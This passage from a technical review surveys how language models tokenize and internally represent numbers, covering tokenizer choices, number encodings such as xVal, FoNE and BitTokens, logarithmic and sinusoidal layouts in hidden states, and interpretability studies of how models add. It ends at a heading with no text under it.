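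Training otherwise identical models with different tokenizers is a fairer test, and in such tests models with single-digit tokens tend to do better. Kreitner and colleagues found this in small models they trained from scratch, and *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) reports the same for multiplication. The difference can disappear on easy problems. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Llama 3 8B, which uses three-digit tokens, got 100% on simple additions, and Gemma 2 9B, which uses single-digit tokens, got 98.5%.

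One explanation is that the tokenizer determines how much of the answer a model must produce at once. If 578 is one token, the model has to get all three digits right in a single pass, and the loss does not show which digit was wrong. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann tested this idea in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) by training tiny models on three-digit addition and choosing the tokens for the problem and the answer separately. Models that wrote the answer digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, whether they read the problem as digits or as whole numbers, while models that wrote it as one token learned less reliably. The input format also mattered. Among models that wrote the answer as one token, the best versions got 98.9% of answers right when they read digits and 85.3% when they read whole numbers.

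Differences in how models tokenize numbers complicate comparisons between them. Of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning that Baeumel and colleagues checked, 83 compared models with different number tokenizers without mentioning the difference. Developers who still prefer three-digit tokens probably do so to save computation, since 1234567 takes three tokens instead of the seven needed with single digits.

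### Decimals, separators, units and exponents

Grouping digits from the left suits the part of a number after the decimal point, because the tenths, hundredths and thousandths always share the first token. *FoNE*, by Zhou, Fu and colleagues, shows that GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 group this way, splitting 12345.6789 into 123|45|.|678|9. Trinity's procedure groups every unbroken string of digits from the right, so 0.678 becomes 0|.|678 but 0.6789 becomes 0|.|6|789. This helps with whole numbers but makes decimals less regular. After a decimal point, a token that usually means a larger number can stand for a smaller amount. The 11 in 9.11 stands for less than the 9 in 9.9, and models have often ranked these two numbers wrongly.

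Separators are also difficult because their meaning depends on the country. In Germany, 1.500 mg is fifteen hundred milligrams, and in the United States it is one and a half. GPT-4o splits the American 922,436.38 into 922|,|436|.|38 and the continental European 922.436,38 into the same digit groups, with the point and comma exchanged. In Reddy and colleagues' analysis, this exchange cut the odds of a correct answer to about a tenth. Numbers with periods between digit groups are rarer in training data and are often internet addresses. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 20 to 60%, so much of the problem was probably in interpreting the format rather than in calculating.

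A unit usually follows its number as one or more separate tokens, and equal quantities can be split into very different tokens. When digits are grouped in threes from the left, 1 g begins with the token 1, while 1000 mg begins with 100 and 0. In scientific notation, the size of a number depends mostly on its last token. For example, computers often write 375 as 3.75e2, which the same rules split into 3|.|75|e|2. Changing the final 2 to a 3 makes the number ten times larger.

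### One token for each number

Several researchers have proposed to avoid cutting numbers up at all. In *xVal* (2023), Golkar, Pettee and colleagues replace every number with the same token and multiply its embedding by the number's value:

$$e(x) = x\,u$$

Here $u$ is a list of numbers that the model learns in training. Close quantities have close embeddings from the start, since 375 becomes $375u$ and 376 becomes $376u$. When the model produces the number token, a separate component computes the value from the hidden state.

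This method's weakness is its limited range. Language models regularly rescale their hidden states to a standard size, which would erase much of the difference between $375u$ and $3750u$. Kreitner and colleagues explain that xVal therefore has to scale all values to between −5 and 5. If the largest number in the data is 5 million, 375 and 376 become 0.000375 and 0.000376, which are hard to tell apart. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) also describes the method as unsuitable for exact arithmetic.

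FoNE keeps the digits by placing each number on several circles of different sizes. For a circle that repeats after $T$ units, the code is

$$\phi(x,T) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi x}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{T}\right]$$

For 375, the circles with $T$ = 10, 100 and 1,000 encode the remainders after division by $T$, which are 5, 75 and 375. The largest circle alone would be enough in principle, but 375 and 376 are only 0.36 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the smallest. Zhou and colleagues took the idea from ordinary language models. Models with various network designs develop similar repeating codes on their own, as *Convergent Evolution* (2026) also reports.

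In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a 38-million-parameter model using FoNE beat a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on addition, subtraction and multiplication. FoNE reached 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition with 1/64 of the training data that ordinary tokens needed.

Circles suit addition because adding a number is a rotation. Adding 20 turns the circle with $T$ = 100 by 72 degrees, which moves 75 to 95. Multiplication has no such shortcut, and Kreitner and colleagues prove that a model must in effect recover the digits, multiply them and encode the result again. Zhou and colleagues got multiplication to work with whole numbers of three or four digits, but FoNE struggled when Kreitner and colleagues tested it on a far wider range of numbers.

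Kreitner and colleagues' own proposal, BitTokens, uses the format in which computers store decimals:

$$v = (-1)^s\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{52} b_i\,2^{-i}\right)2^{E-1023}$$

The embedding has one entry for each of the 64 bits that encode the sign $s$, the exponent $E$ and the digits $b_i$. The number 375 is $1.46484375\times 2^8$, so $E$ is $8+1023=1031$. To multiply two numbers, a model can add the exponents and multiply the factors in front of the powers of two. The embedding also includes the bits of $1/v$ to make division easier.

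In models with 117 million parameters, BitTokens were nearly perfect for comparisons and the four basic arithmetic operations. Ordinary digit tokens were better for calculating averages, perhaps because a model that writes one digit at a time gets several passes to work on the answer.

Results are less clear when researchers add a new encoding to an existing model. Jin, Chen and colleagues (*GeoNum*, 2026) compared several methods on Llama 3.2 1B, measuring how often answers were within 1% of the correct value. On one set of decimal calculations, plain fine-tuning with ordinary tokens got 88%, FoNE 81% and xVal 73%. FoNE beat plain fine-tuning 47% to 40% on a second set, but lost 15% to 52% on a third. GeoNum, which combines digits with a circle for the part after the decimal point, beat plain fine-tuning on the first two sets but did worse on the third. The comparison may have been biased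 because Jin and colleagues were testing rivals of their own method, but such bias would not easily explain the good results for plain fine-tuning.

These encodings remain research prototypes. To use one in a general-purpose model, developers would have to add new input and output components and train the model to use them. They would also need a way to identify which digits in a text are quantities, because an encoding based on value makes 3.1 and 3.10 identical, which is right for a weight but wrong for a software version. Kreitner and colleagues list number formats and the appropriate precision of answers among the unsolved problems, and their own software does not yet read scientific notation as one value.

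Developers can already improve a model's arithmetic without changing how it encodes numbers. GPT-5's share of exact answers on Kreitner and colleagues' multiplication problems rose from 14.2% to 97.8% at its highest reasoning setting, though it wrote an average of 8,749 tokens per problem instead of 21. Using a calculator takes less computation. A better encoding would therefore matter most where a model has to judge a quantity quickly and without tools.

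### Penalizing a wrong digit by its distance

A less drastic change keeps the tokenizer and alters the training loss. As the ordinary loss ignores how far a wrong number is from the right one, Zausinger and colleagues proposed in 2025 to add a number token loss. In the version that *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* uses for comparison, the total is

$$L = -\log p_y + \alpha\sum_j \hat p_j\,|v_j-v_y|$$

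Here $y$ is the correct token, $v_j$ is the numerical value of token $j$, and $\hat p_j$ is its probability among the number tokens. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the additional term. Suppose the correct digit is 3 and a model gives it a probability of 60%. The additional term is $0.4\alpha$ if the other 40% goes to 4, and $2.4\alpha$ if it goes to 9.

Another version squares the difference between the correct value and the average predicted value. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) notes that this penalty can have more than one minimum. If the correct digit is 5 and the model gives 4 and 6 a probability of 50% each, the average is 5 and the penalty is zero, even though the model gives 5 no probability.

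With single-digit tokens, even the first version measures how far off each digit is, not how far off the whole number is. If the target is 375, predicting 475 and predicting 376 get the same penalty, although one is off by 100 and the other by 1.

In *HouseholdBench* (2026), a test of how well models predict households' economic behavior, fine-tuning with the number token loss gave better numerical and probability predictions than ordinary fine-tuning and took about 1% more computation.

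Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, argue against using numerical distance in the loss at all, because digits also occur in dates, addresses and serial numbers, where a near miss is no better than any other mistake. They also point out that trained models do not arrange digits neatly by size. In their example, 0 is closer to 8 than to 1. This is weak evidence, since the ordinary loss gives a model little reason to arrange digits by size. Their experiments are more persuasive. On seven mathematics benchmarks with four open models, a loss that concentrates probability on the correct digit, regardless of distance, gave more accurate answers than the number token loss.

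## How numbers are laid out inside the model

A hidden state in Llama 3 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The numbers 374, 375 and 376 each have such a point, and their layout is the pattern of distances and directions between the points. The points might lie along a line in order of size, or 375 might lie close to 475 because they share their last two digits. Researchers have proposed several layouts, and much of their apparent disagreement arises because their methods detect different patterns.

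### A direction for size

The simplest proposal is that one direction in this space represents size, and larger numbers lie further along it. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, searched for such a direction by training linear probes at each layer. For numerical stability, these probes, like those of Yuchi and colleagues, predicted $\log_2 x$ instead of the number $x$. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values but were rarely exact.

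The word "linearly" in the title means that the probe computes a weighted sum, not that the numbers are evenly spaced. When the target is a logarithm, a perfect linear probe puts 10 and 20 as far apart as 100 and 200. The study's probes predicted logarithms throughout, so their success is no evidence for even spacing. Cacioli nevertheless describes the study as evidence for even spacing, which would contradict other evidence for logarithmic spacing.

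A good linear fit still allows large errors. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, reconstructed numbers from the embeddings of models from several major providers with an R² of at least 0.95. For numbers spread evenly from 0 to 999, an R² of 0.95 corresponds to a typical error of about 65, so 375 could come out as 310 or 440. Reconstruction was worse for numbers with more decimal places. The main directions of variation explained less than 40% of the differences between embeddings, which Davies and colleagues regard as a sign of substantial noise. Some of that noise may be information about digits, which a number line does not represent.

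### Logarithmic compression

A probe trained to predict logarithms cannot show how a model spaces numbers, because the researcher chose the scale in advance. Principal component analysis (PCA) avoids this problem because it finds the direction along which a set of points varies most without using the values of the numbers.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, applied PCA to six open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts such as "14=14, 1003=1003, 95=95, 108=" and took the hidden state at the last equals sign. The numbers came from groups around 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. If $\bar x_i$ is the average position of the group around $10^i$, the gaps between neighboring groups should follow

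$$\bar x_{i+1}-\bar x_i \approx \alpha\,\beta^{\,i}$$

On a logarithmic line, every tenfold increase covers the same distance, so $\beta$ is 1. On an evenly spaced line, each tenfold increase covers ten times the distance of the one before, so $\beta$ is 10. The six models had values between 0.54 and 1.33, much closer to the 1 of a logarithmic line than to the 10 of an evenly spaced one.

There are three reasons for caution. First, the main direction in Llama 3.1 8B ordered the numbers poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.41, compared with at least 0.93 in the other five models. Second, length may explain part of the order. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with random letter strings that took up as many tokens as the numbers, and in Pythia 2.8B and Mistral 7B the strings lined up by length almost as well as the numbers did by size. Third, the result depends on which direction is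 used. When they used a method that takes the true values into account, $\beta$ rose to about 2 in the two Llama 3 models and to almost 15 in Mistral 7B, though with very large uncertainty.

Cacioli avoided choosing a direction by measuring the distances between whole hidden states. The study put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity", and averaged each number's hidden states over the sentences. This gave 325 pairs of numbers, whose distances Cacioli compared with three formulas:

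$$|n_1-n_2| \qquad |\log n_1-\log n_2| \qquad |n_1^{\,c}-n_2^{\,c}|$$

The first formula describes even spacing and the second logarithmic spacing. The third ranges from even spacing at $c=1$ to nearly logarithmic spacing when $c$ is close to 0.

In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the distances had a rank correlation of .93 to .96 with the logarithmic pattern and .51 to .69 with the linear one. The logarithmic pattern also fitted better in all 16 of the later layers that Cacioli examined in this model, and in the same layers of Mistral 7B. The best value of $c$ was about 0.01. The logarithmic pattern's advantage was less clear in Qwen 2.5 7B, with correlations of up to .79 in most layers.

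The number of digits is a less likely explanation. In Cacioli's analysis, it accounted for 8 to 15% of the variation in distances, while the logarithm of size accounted for 55 to 63%. Word frequency did not explain the pattern, since 26 nouns about as common as the numbers showed no similar layout. Cacioli acknowledges that a rank correlation cannot distinguish a logarithm from every other smooth compressed scale. The safest conclusion is that distances between these hidden states reflect ratios much more than differences.

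Durations and lengths showed compression too, but the layout depended on the unit. Equal amounts in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", had less similar representations than different amounts in the same unit. If the same is true of masses, a model would need further processing to treat 1 g and 1000 mg as the same dose.

### One circle per digit

A compressed line is useful for judging rough size but poorly suited to exact values. The base-10 logarithms of 375 and 376 are 2.574 and 2.575, so on a logarithmic line from 1 to 1,000 the two numbers are less than 1/2,000 of the line's length apart. A model that can copy 375 without changing it to 376 must have more precise information somewhere.

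Levy and Geva looked for it in the digits. They proposed that a model represents each digit $d$ as a point on its own circle:

$$\text{circle}(d)=\left[\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right]$$

The digits 0 to 9 are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, so 9 lies next to 0. For 375, the hundreds digit is at 108 degrees, the tens digit at 252 and the units digit at 180.

To test this, Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit place. Each probe finds two directions in the hidden state, reads off an angle and converts it to a digit. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. The 91% accuracy mentioned earlier for Llama 3 8B is an average over all layers from the third on, and Mistral 7B reached 92%. In Mistral's best layer, the probes got all 200 test numbers right. When they wrote the numbers in bases other than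 10, accuracy was usually no higher than 20%.

The probe for the whole value used a single circle and almost always failed. With 2,000 positions on one circle, neighboring numbers are only 0.18 degrees apart, so even a fairly accurate reading would usually give the wrong number. The model may therefore still have information about overall size.

Numbers that are close on the logarithmic line can be far apart on the digit circles, and the reverse:

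| Pair | Distance on the line (base-10 logarithm) | Change on the digit circles |
|---|---|---|
| 375 and 376 | 0.001 | units by 36 degrees |
| 375 and 475 | 0.103 | hundreds by 36 degrees |
| 375 and 325 | 0.062 | tens by 180 degrees |
| 399 and 400 | 0.001 | all three digits by 36 degrees |

The third pair is the example from Levy and Geva's intervention, which rotated the tens circle by half a turn. This moves the 7 from 252 degrees to 432, which is the same as 72, the position of the 2, so it should turn 375 into 325. Depending on the digit, such half-turns gave exactly the predicted answer in 10 to 15% of cases and a close one in 47 to 50%.

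To get these results, Levy and Geva also multiplied the reversed part of the hidden state by 19. They chose the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. Ordinary text probably never produces such a hidden state, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much the model normally relies on the circles.

The circles don't seem to depend entirely on written digits. The probes also decode number words from "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B without further training, with 68.6% accuracy in the best layer.

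Levy and Geva suggest that digit circles make a model less sensitive to noise. If a model stored 120 only as a magnitude, an error of 1% could turn it into 121. On a digit circle, an error of 1% is much smaller than the 36 degrees between neighboring digits, so the model can still recover the right one.

### Waves and the helix

The circle for the units digit is a wave with a period of 10, because it repeats every ten numbers. Models also have waves with other periods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) ran the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on every number from 0 to 360 and applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different lengths. They found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones.

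They combined these three waves with a fourth, of period 100, and a straight line:

$$h(a)\approx C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\!\top}$$

Here $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ comes from fitting the formula to the hidden states. With only one wave, the formula describes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, in which increasing numbers go around a circle while moving steadily along a line. The number 75 is at 180 degrees on the circle for period 2, 0 degrees for period 5, 180 degrees for period 10 and 270 degrees for period 100.

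Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this helix when it adds numbers from 0 to 99. They changed one number in a problem, which changed the model's answer, and then overwrote that number's hidden state with a reconstruction of the original. A larger rise in the model's score for the original answer meant that the reconstruction contained more useful information. The true hidden state raised the score by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, so the line added little. Nine PCA components raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix also fitted hidden states in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

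However, the helix doesn't fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers. When the model had to multiply a number by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16, while the PCA components raised it by 6.65. The PCA components also did better for whole-number division and for a simple equation.

The straight line seems to conflict with the evidence for compression. On a logarithmic line, 10 would lie halfway between 1 and 100, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found roughly even spacing from 0 to 99. They measured one direction after the first layer of GPT-J, whereas Cacioli measured the whole distance between representations in the later layers of other models. The position along Kantamneni and Tegmark's line also jumped at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

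Waves can also make the similarities between digits look disorderly. For example, Zheng and colleagues observed that 0 can be closer to 8 than to 1. Suppose a model represents digits by waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, all equally strong. The squared distance is then 5.0 between 0 and 8, and 5.8 between 0 and 1. Here 8 is nearer because it is even, like 0, which outweighs 1 being closer in value.

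### The same waves in many models

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of probe on the input embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. One was built for even spacing, one for logarithmic spacing, one for a binary code and one for a sinusoidal code, in which a number's positions on many waves identify it. The models came from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each number has only one input embedding, so the researchers had to test the probes on numbers the probes had not been trained on.

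The sinusoidal probe was the most accurate and recovered almost every number in most models. In the smallest Llama model, it failed only on 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues tested it on random vectors and shuffled embeddings, it recovered nothing, so the probe could not have produced the result by itself.

OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its input embeddings showed little sinusoidal structure, yet it got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A model therefore does not need a regular sinusoidal code in its input embeddings to be good at simple arithmetic. It might create one in later layers or use a different code.

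*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared these codes across models. In the input embeddings of eight models from the same three families, the 63 strongest waves for number tokens had the same frequencies in every model. The paper uses 63 because it was the largest count with perfect agreement, which makes the result look a little neater than it is. But the frequencies for other tokens that the models had in common did not agree in this way.

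They also probed the hidden states of numbers in recipes, legal dates, mathematics problems and lists of medical codes. For a hidden state, their probe gives every possible number $n$ a score:

$$\text{score}(n)=\sum_j z_j\,a_j\,\sin(f_j n+\varphi_j)$$

The values $z_j$ come from the hidden state, and the probe learns the strength $a_j$, frequency $f_j$ and starting point $\varphi_j$ of each wave. A wave with period 10 adds the same amount to the scores of 365, 375 and 385, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. With enough waves of different periods, only one number has the highest total score.

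Accuracy was usually above 90% across the layers of six models, and most of the weaker results came from the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one middle layer also worked on other middle layers, so the representation of numbers changes little across these layers.

The kind of text the probes were trained on mattered more. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not work well on ordinary text. This makes the results of Štefánik and colleagues more relevant to a patient's notes than experiments on bare numbers or sums.

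### How the layouts can coexist

A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a line and many circles. A simple combined model would be

$$h(n)\approx u\log n+\sum_T\left(p_T\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}+q_T\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)+\text{context}$$

where $u$, $p_T$ and $q_T$ are different directions. If these directions are at right angles, the model can change a number's position on one circle without changing its position on the line. A probe for the logarithm would read the first term, and a probe for digits would read the waves. Both could succeed on the same hidden state of 375.

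Digit circles and waves may be largely the same thing. For the units digit, the circle and the wave with period 10 are identical. For the tens digit, Levy and Geva's circle puts all numbers from 370 to 379 at 252 degrees, while a wave with period 100 spreads them from 252 to about 284 degrees. A probe could still estimate the tens digit fairly well from the wave.

Cacioli's study does not refute the sinusoidal findings, although it reports no evidence of a repeating pattern. Cacioli planned to test for one only if the smooth formulas fitted very poorly, with an R² below .20 in most layers. The fit was never that poor, so Cacioli never ran the test. The study's widely spaced numbers are suitable for testing overall size, but they would have made a repeating pattern hard to detect. Of the 17 numbers from 10 upward, all except the number 15 end in 0, so they share almost the same position on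 the units circle.

There is some direct evidence that models represent different properties of a number in different directions. Hu and colleagues studied the numbers 1 to 9 in four models, including Qwen2.5-Math. In that model, the direction separating odd from even numbers was nearly at a right angle (88.8 degrees) to the direction for size. The direction for prime numbers was at 68.8 degrees to the size direction, perhaps because larger numbers are less often prime.

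A number's position inside the model also depends on the context. Hu and colleagues used sentences for different tasks, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" and "The number after two is three." The main directions of variation in one task usually explained less than 20% of the variation in another. Yet the numbers kept similar relations to each other, and after a linear transformation the correlations between tasks were typically .80 to .90. Matching nine numbers is easier than matching a thousand, so these correlations may overstate the similarity. But when Hu and colleagues shuffled the numbers in separate tests, the match was much worse, which suggests that the shared structure is real.

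When a model lays out numbers in order along a line, its later processing may not preserve that order. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In Qwen3 4B, the heads that transformed these layouts largely kept the order of indentation levels, with rank correlations of at least 0.77. For numbers, the correlations were 0.23 or lower. Later components may therefore not receive the order that a researcher finds at one point in the model.

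### Numbers with several tokens

Most of these experiments used numbers up to 999, each of which is a single token in many models. For a longer number, such as 3750, the last token's hidden state must also include information from the earlier tokens.

Štefánik and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.2 1B with numbers of two to six tokens in news articles. Their probe recovered the second-to-last token from the last token's hidden state with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens (a billion and up) and was close to zero for the fifth token back. The first tokens matter most for a number's size, so a probe on the last token would miss the most important part of a very long number. The model itself can still attend to the earlier tokens.

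Few doses or laboratory values have ten digits, so this limit matters more for budgets and populations than for medicine. However, the test did not cover decimals, which are common in medicine.

The results depended heavily on the choice of probe. A general-purpose tool for reading hidden states recovered number tokens only up to two places back, with just 50% accuracy. Used alone, it would have suggested that the model loses much more of the number than it does.

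### Where the layouts come from

One explanation for the compression is that small numbers appear more often in text. Cacioli counted about 6 million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that the frequency of a number $n$ was roughly proportional to $n^{-0.77}$. Efficient coding would then favor finer distinctions among small numbers than among large ones, as with people.

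But efficient coding predicts less compression than Cacioli found. With an exponent of 0.77, the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 should get about 18%, 30% and 52% of the levels, whereas a logarithmic scale would give each range a third. The ideal scale is then $n^{0.23}$, but the models' distances fitted an exponent of about 0.01. Cacioli considers the observed frequencies close enough to $1/n$ to produce approximately logarithmic compression. The frequencies explain why models compress numbers, but not why the compression is so strong.

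The evidence is also only a correlation, because Cacioli did not train models on text with different number frequencies. But the logarithmic layout was at least as clear in the version of Llama 3 8B that had not been trained to follow instructions as in the version that had, so the layout probably comes from the initial training on text.

*Convergent Evolution* studied the waves in controlled experiments, training small models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text and changing the text, the network design or the training method. It found that waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 appear even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the text. This is probably because people write round numbers more often.

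A wave in the data does not guarantee that a model can use it. Knowing how common 370 is would not tell anyone that it ends in 0, since many other numbers are equally common. The researchers therefore also tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding. They scored the probes by

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\frac{1}{T}}{1-\frac{1}{T}}$$

with $T=10$ for the last digit, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100%. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, scored 85%. An older design called an LSTM had an even stronger wave with period 10 but scored close to 0. Its embeddings differed by last digit on average, but individual numbers overlapped so much that the probe could not tell them apart.

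The next step was to find out which parts of the text made the last digit readable in the transformer:

- When the researchers replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, the waves remained but the score fell to the level of guessing.
- When they replaced the numbers in a text with a sequence of numbers from other documents, the score was 29%. The numbers still had their usual neighboring numbers but no longer fitted the words.
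- When the model could see only one number at a time, with its surrounding words, the score was 45%. With up to eight numbers at a time, it was 77%.

The frequencies alone produce the waves, but a usable digit code depends on the words and other numbers that occur near each number. This fits the training objective, which rewards representing the last digit only if it helps predict other tokens.

Arithmetic provides another route. When *Convergent Evolution* trained models only on addition with numbers of up to nine digits, in tokens of three digits each, they developed clear waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Each token of the answer must satisfy

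$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the matching tokens of the two numbers and $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1. After 999 the value returns to 0, as on a circle. When all the numbers and sums fitted into one token, nothing had to wrap around, and the models did not reliably develop these waves. The way a tokenizer splits numbers can therefore affect their layout.

The remainders a model encodes also depend on the number base. Models trained on addition in base 15 developed codes for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, instead of 2, 5 and 10.

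Researchers could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from existing models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. This makes the repeating code the best-supported layout for large models. The evidence for logarithmic compression comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Nobody has published a test of either layout inside the strongest closed models of late 2026.

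### Comparison with human number representation

The clearest similarity between people and these models is that both compress larger numbers, representing 10 and 20 as more different than 100 and 110. The Mundurucu number-line results, the recordings from monkey neurons, and Cacioli's distances between hidden states all point to a roughly logarithmic scale. Educated adults can also place numerals evenly on a line, but this is a response to a task, and the distances between hidden states are a closer match to the neuron recordings.

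The digit circles have no established human counterpart. People do process tens and units separately to some extent, as the slower comparison of 47 and 62 shows, but this does not imply that the brain represents 9 as next to 0. A small error on the tens circle could turn 395 into 305, while a small error in an approximate magnitude would give something like 390 or 400.

A similar layout is also weak evidence that a brain and a language model process numbers similarly. Both can compress numbers because small numbers are common in what they learn from, and then use the compressed numbers differently. For example, Cacioli's interventions had little effect at the layer of Llama 3 8B with the clearest logarithmic layout. To find out whether a model judges quantities as people do, researchers have to examine its answers and errors as well as how it lays out numbers.

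## How models calculate, and the errors they make

Llama 3.1 8B completes "36+59=" with 95 in a single pass, without writing down a carry. A model could have memorized a sum this short, but memorization can't explain correct answers to longer ones. Levy and Geva point out that Llama 3 8B gets about half of all sums of seven two-digit numbers right. There are about 10¹⁴ such sums, far more than its training text could contain, so the model must calculate. Researchers have proposed several accounts of how, mostly based on studies of open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters adding numbers that are single tokens.

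### Adding by rotation

GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number partly by its positions on circles that repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that these models add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Circle repeats after | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the answer is odd |
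| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | its last two digits are 95 |

As in FoNE, the smaller circles separate neighbors such as 94 and 95, which nearly coincide on the largest one.

GPT-J seems to add in three stages. First, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the representations of 36 and 59 to the last token, the equals sign. The other two stages happen mainly in the feed-forward blocks. Each layer has one of these blocks, which contains thousands of simple units called neurons and processes one token at a time. The blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a representation of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers.

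The middle stage is the least understood. A network could add two angles with the identity

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in GPT-J.

A line may be too imprecise for exact addition, which could explain why a model would use circles when it also has a line. A straight line fitted to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 had an R² of 0.997. For sums up to about 100, adding numbers by their positions on this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Even with such a close fit, the typical error is about 1.6, and an error of more than 0.5 is enough to reach the wrong whole number.

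The rotation account fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than it fits GPT-J and Pythia. Llama is also more accurate at adding numbers below 100, with 98.0% correct, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method.

### Six months after August

Later work found stronger evidence of circles by asking Llama 3.1 8B about the calendar. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama answers these questions using ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of their own and could find the answer by going halfway around.

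They showed this by taking the part of the hidden state at layer 18 that held the result of "six months after August" and inserting it into an unrelated addition problem. The model then tended to answer 14, and never the name of a month. Inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months likewise made the model answer "February".

Sometimes the model answered 114 instead of 14. This makes sense if it adds on circles, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle that repeats after 2, 5, 10 or 100.

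The same mechanism handles weekdays, hours and plain sums. It depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward block. When Feucht and colleagues switched these off, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the block instead reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gave more probability to the numbers just above and below the right answer.

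*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company Goodfire's own summary of this research, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The researchers had to enlarge the circles to about ten times their natural size before moving the model's position on them changed its answer. They also studied only one model, and they don't know how it turns 14 into February.

Many calendar questions go wrong at that last step. Llama often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", for which the answer is June. Yet when Feucht and colleagues moved the results of such failed questions into addition problems, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

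### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found a different method in one of the company's commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It traced the sum 36 + 59 through the model and found two paths that work in parallel. One adds approximate amounts and gets roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

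The last-digit path works like a lookup table. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a component that activates when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The reviewer compares this to memorizing multiplication tables. According to the triple-code model, people also combine a rough sense of magnitude with memorized number facts, so in outline Haiku's method resembles human calculation more than the circles do.

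It also suggests how a model could make a characteristic error, in which the answer is wrong by exactly 10. If the approximate path had produced 89 instead of 92, the model would have answered 85, the closest number ending in 5.

This evidence is indirect because the method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*, traces calculations through a replacement model whose more interpretable components approximate the original feed-forward blocks. A path in the replacement may differ from the one Haiku itself uses.

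### Many narrow rules

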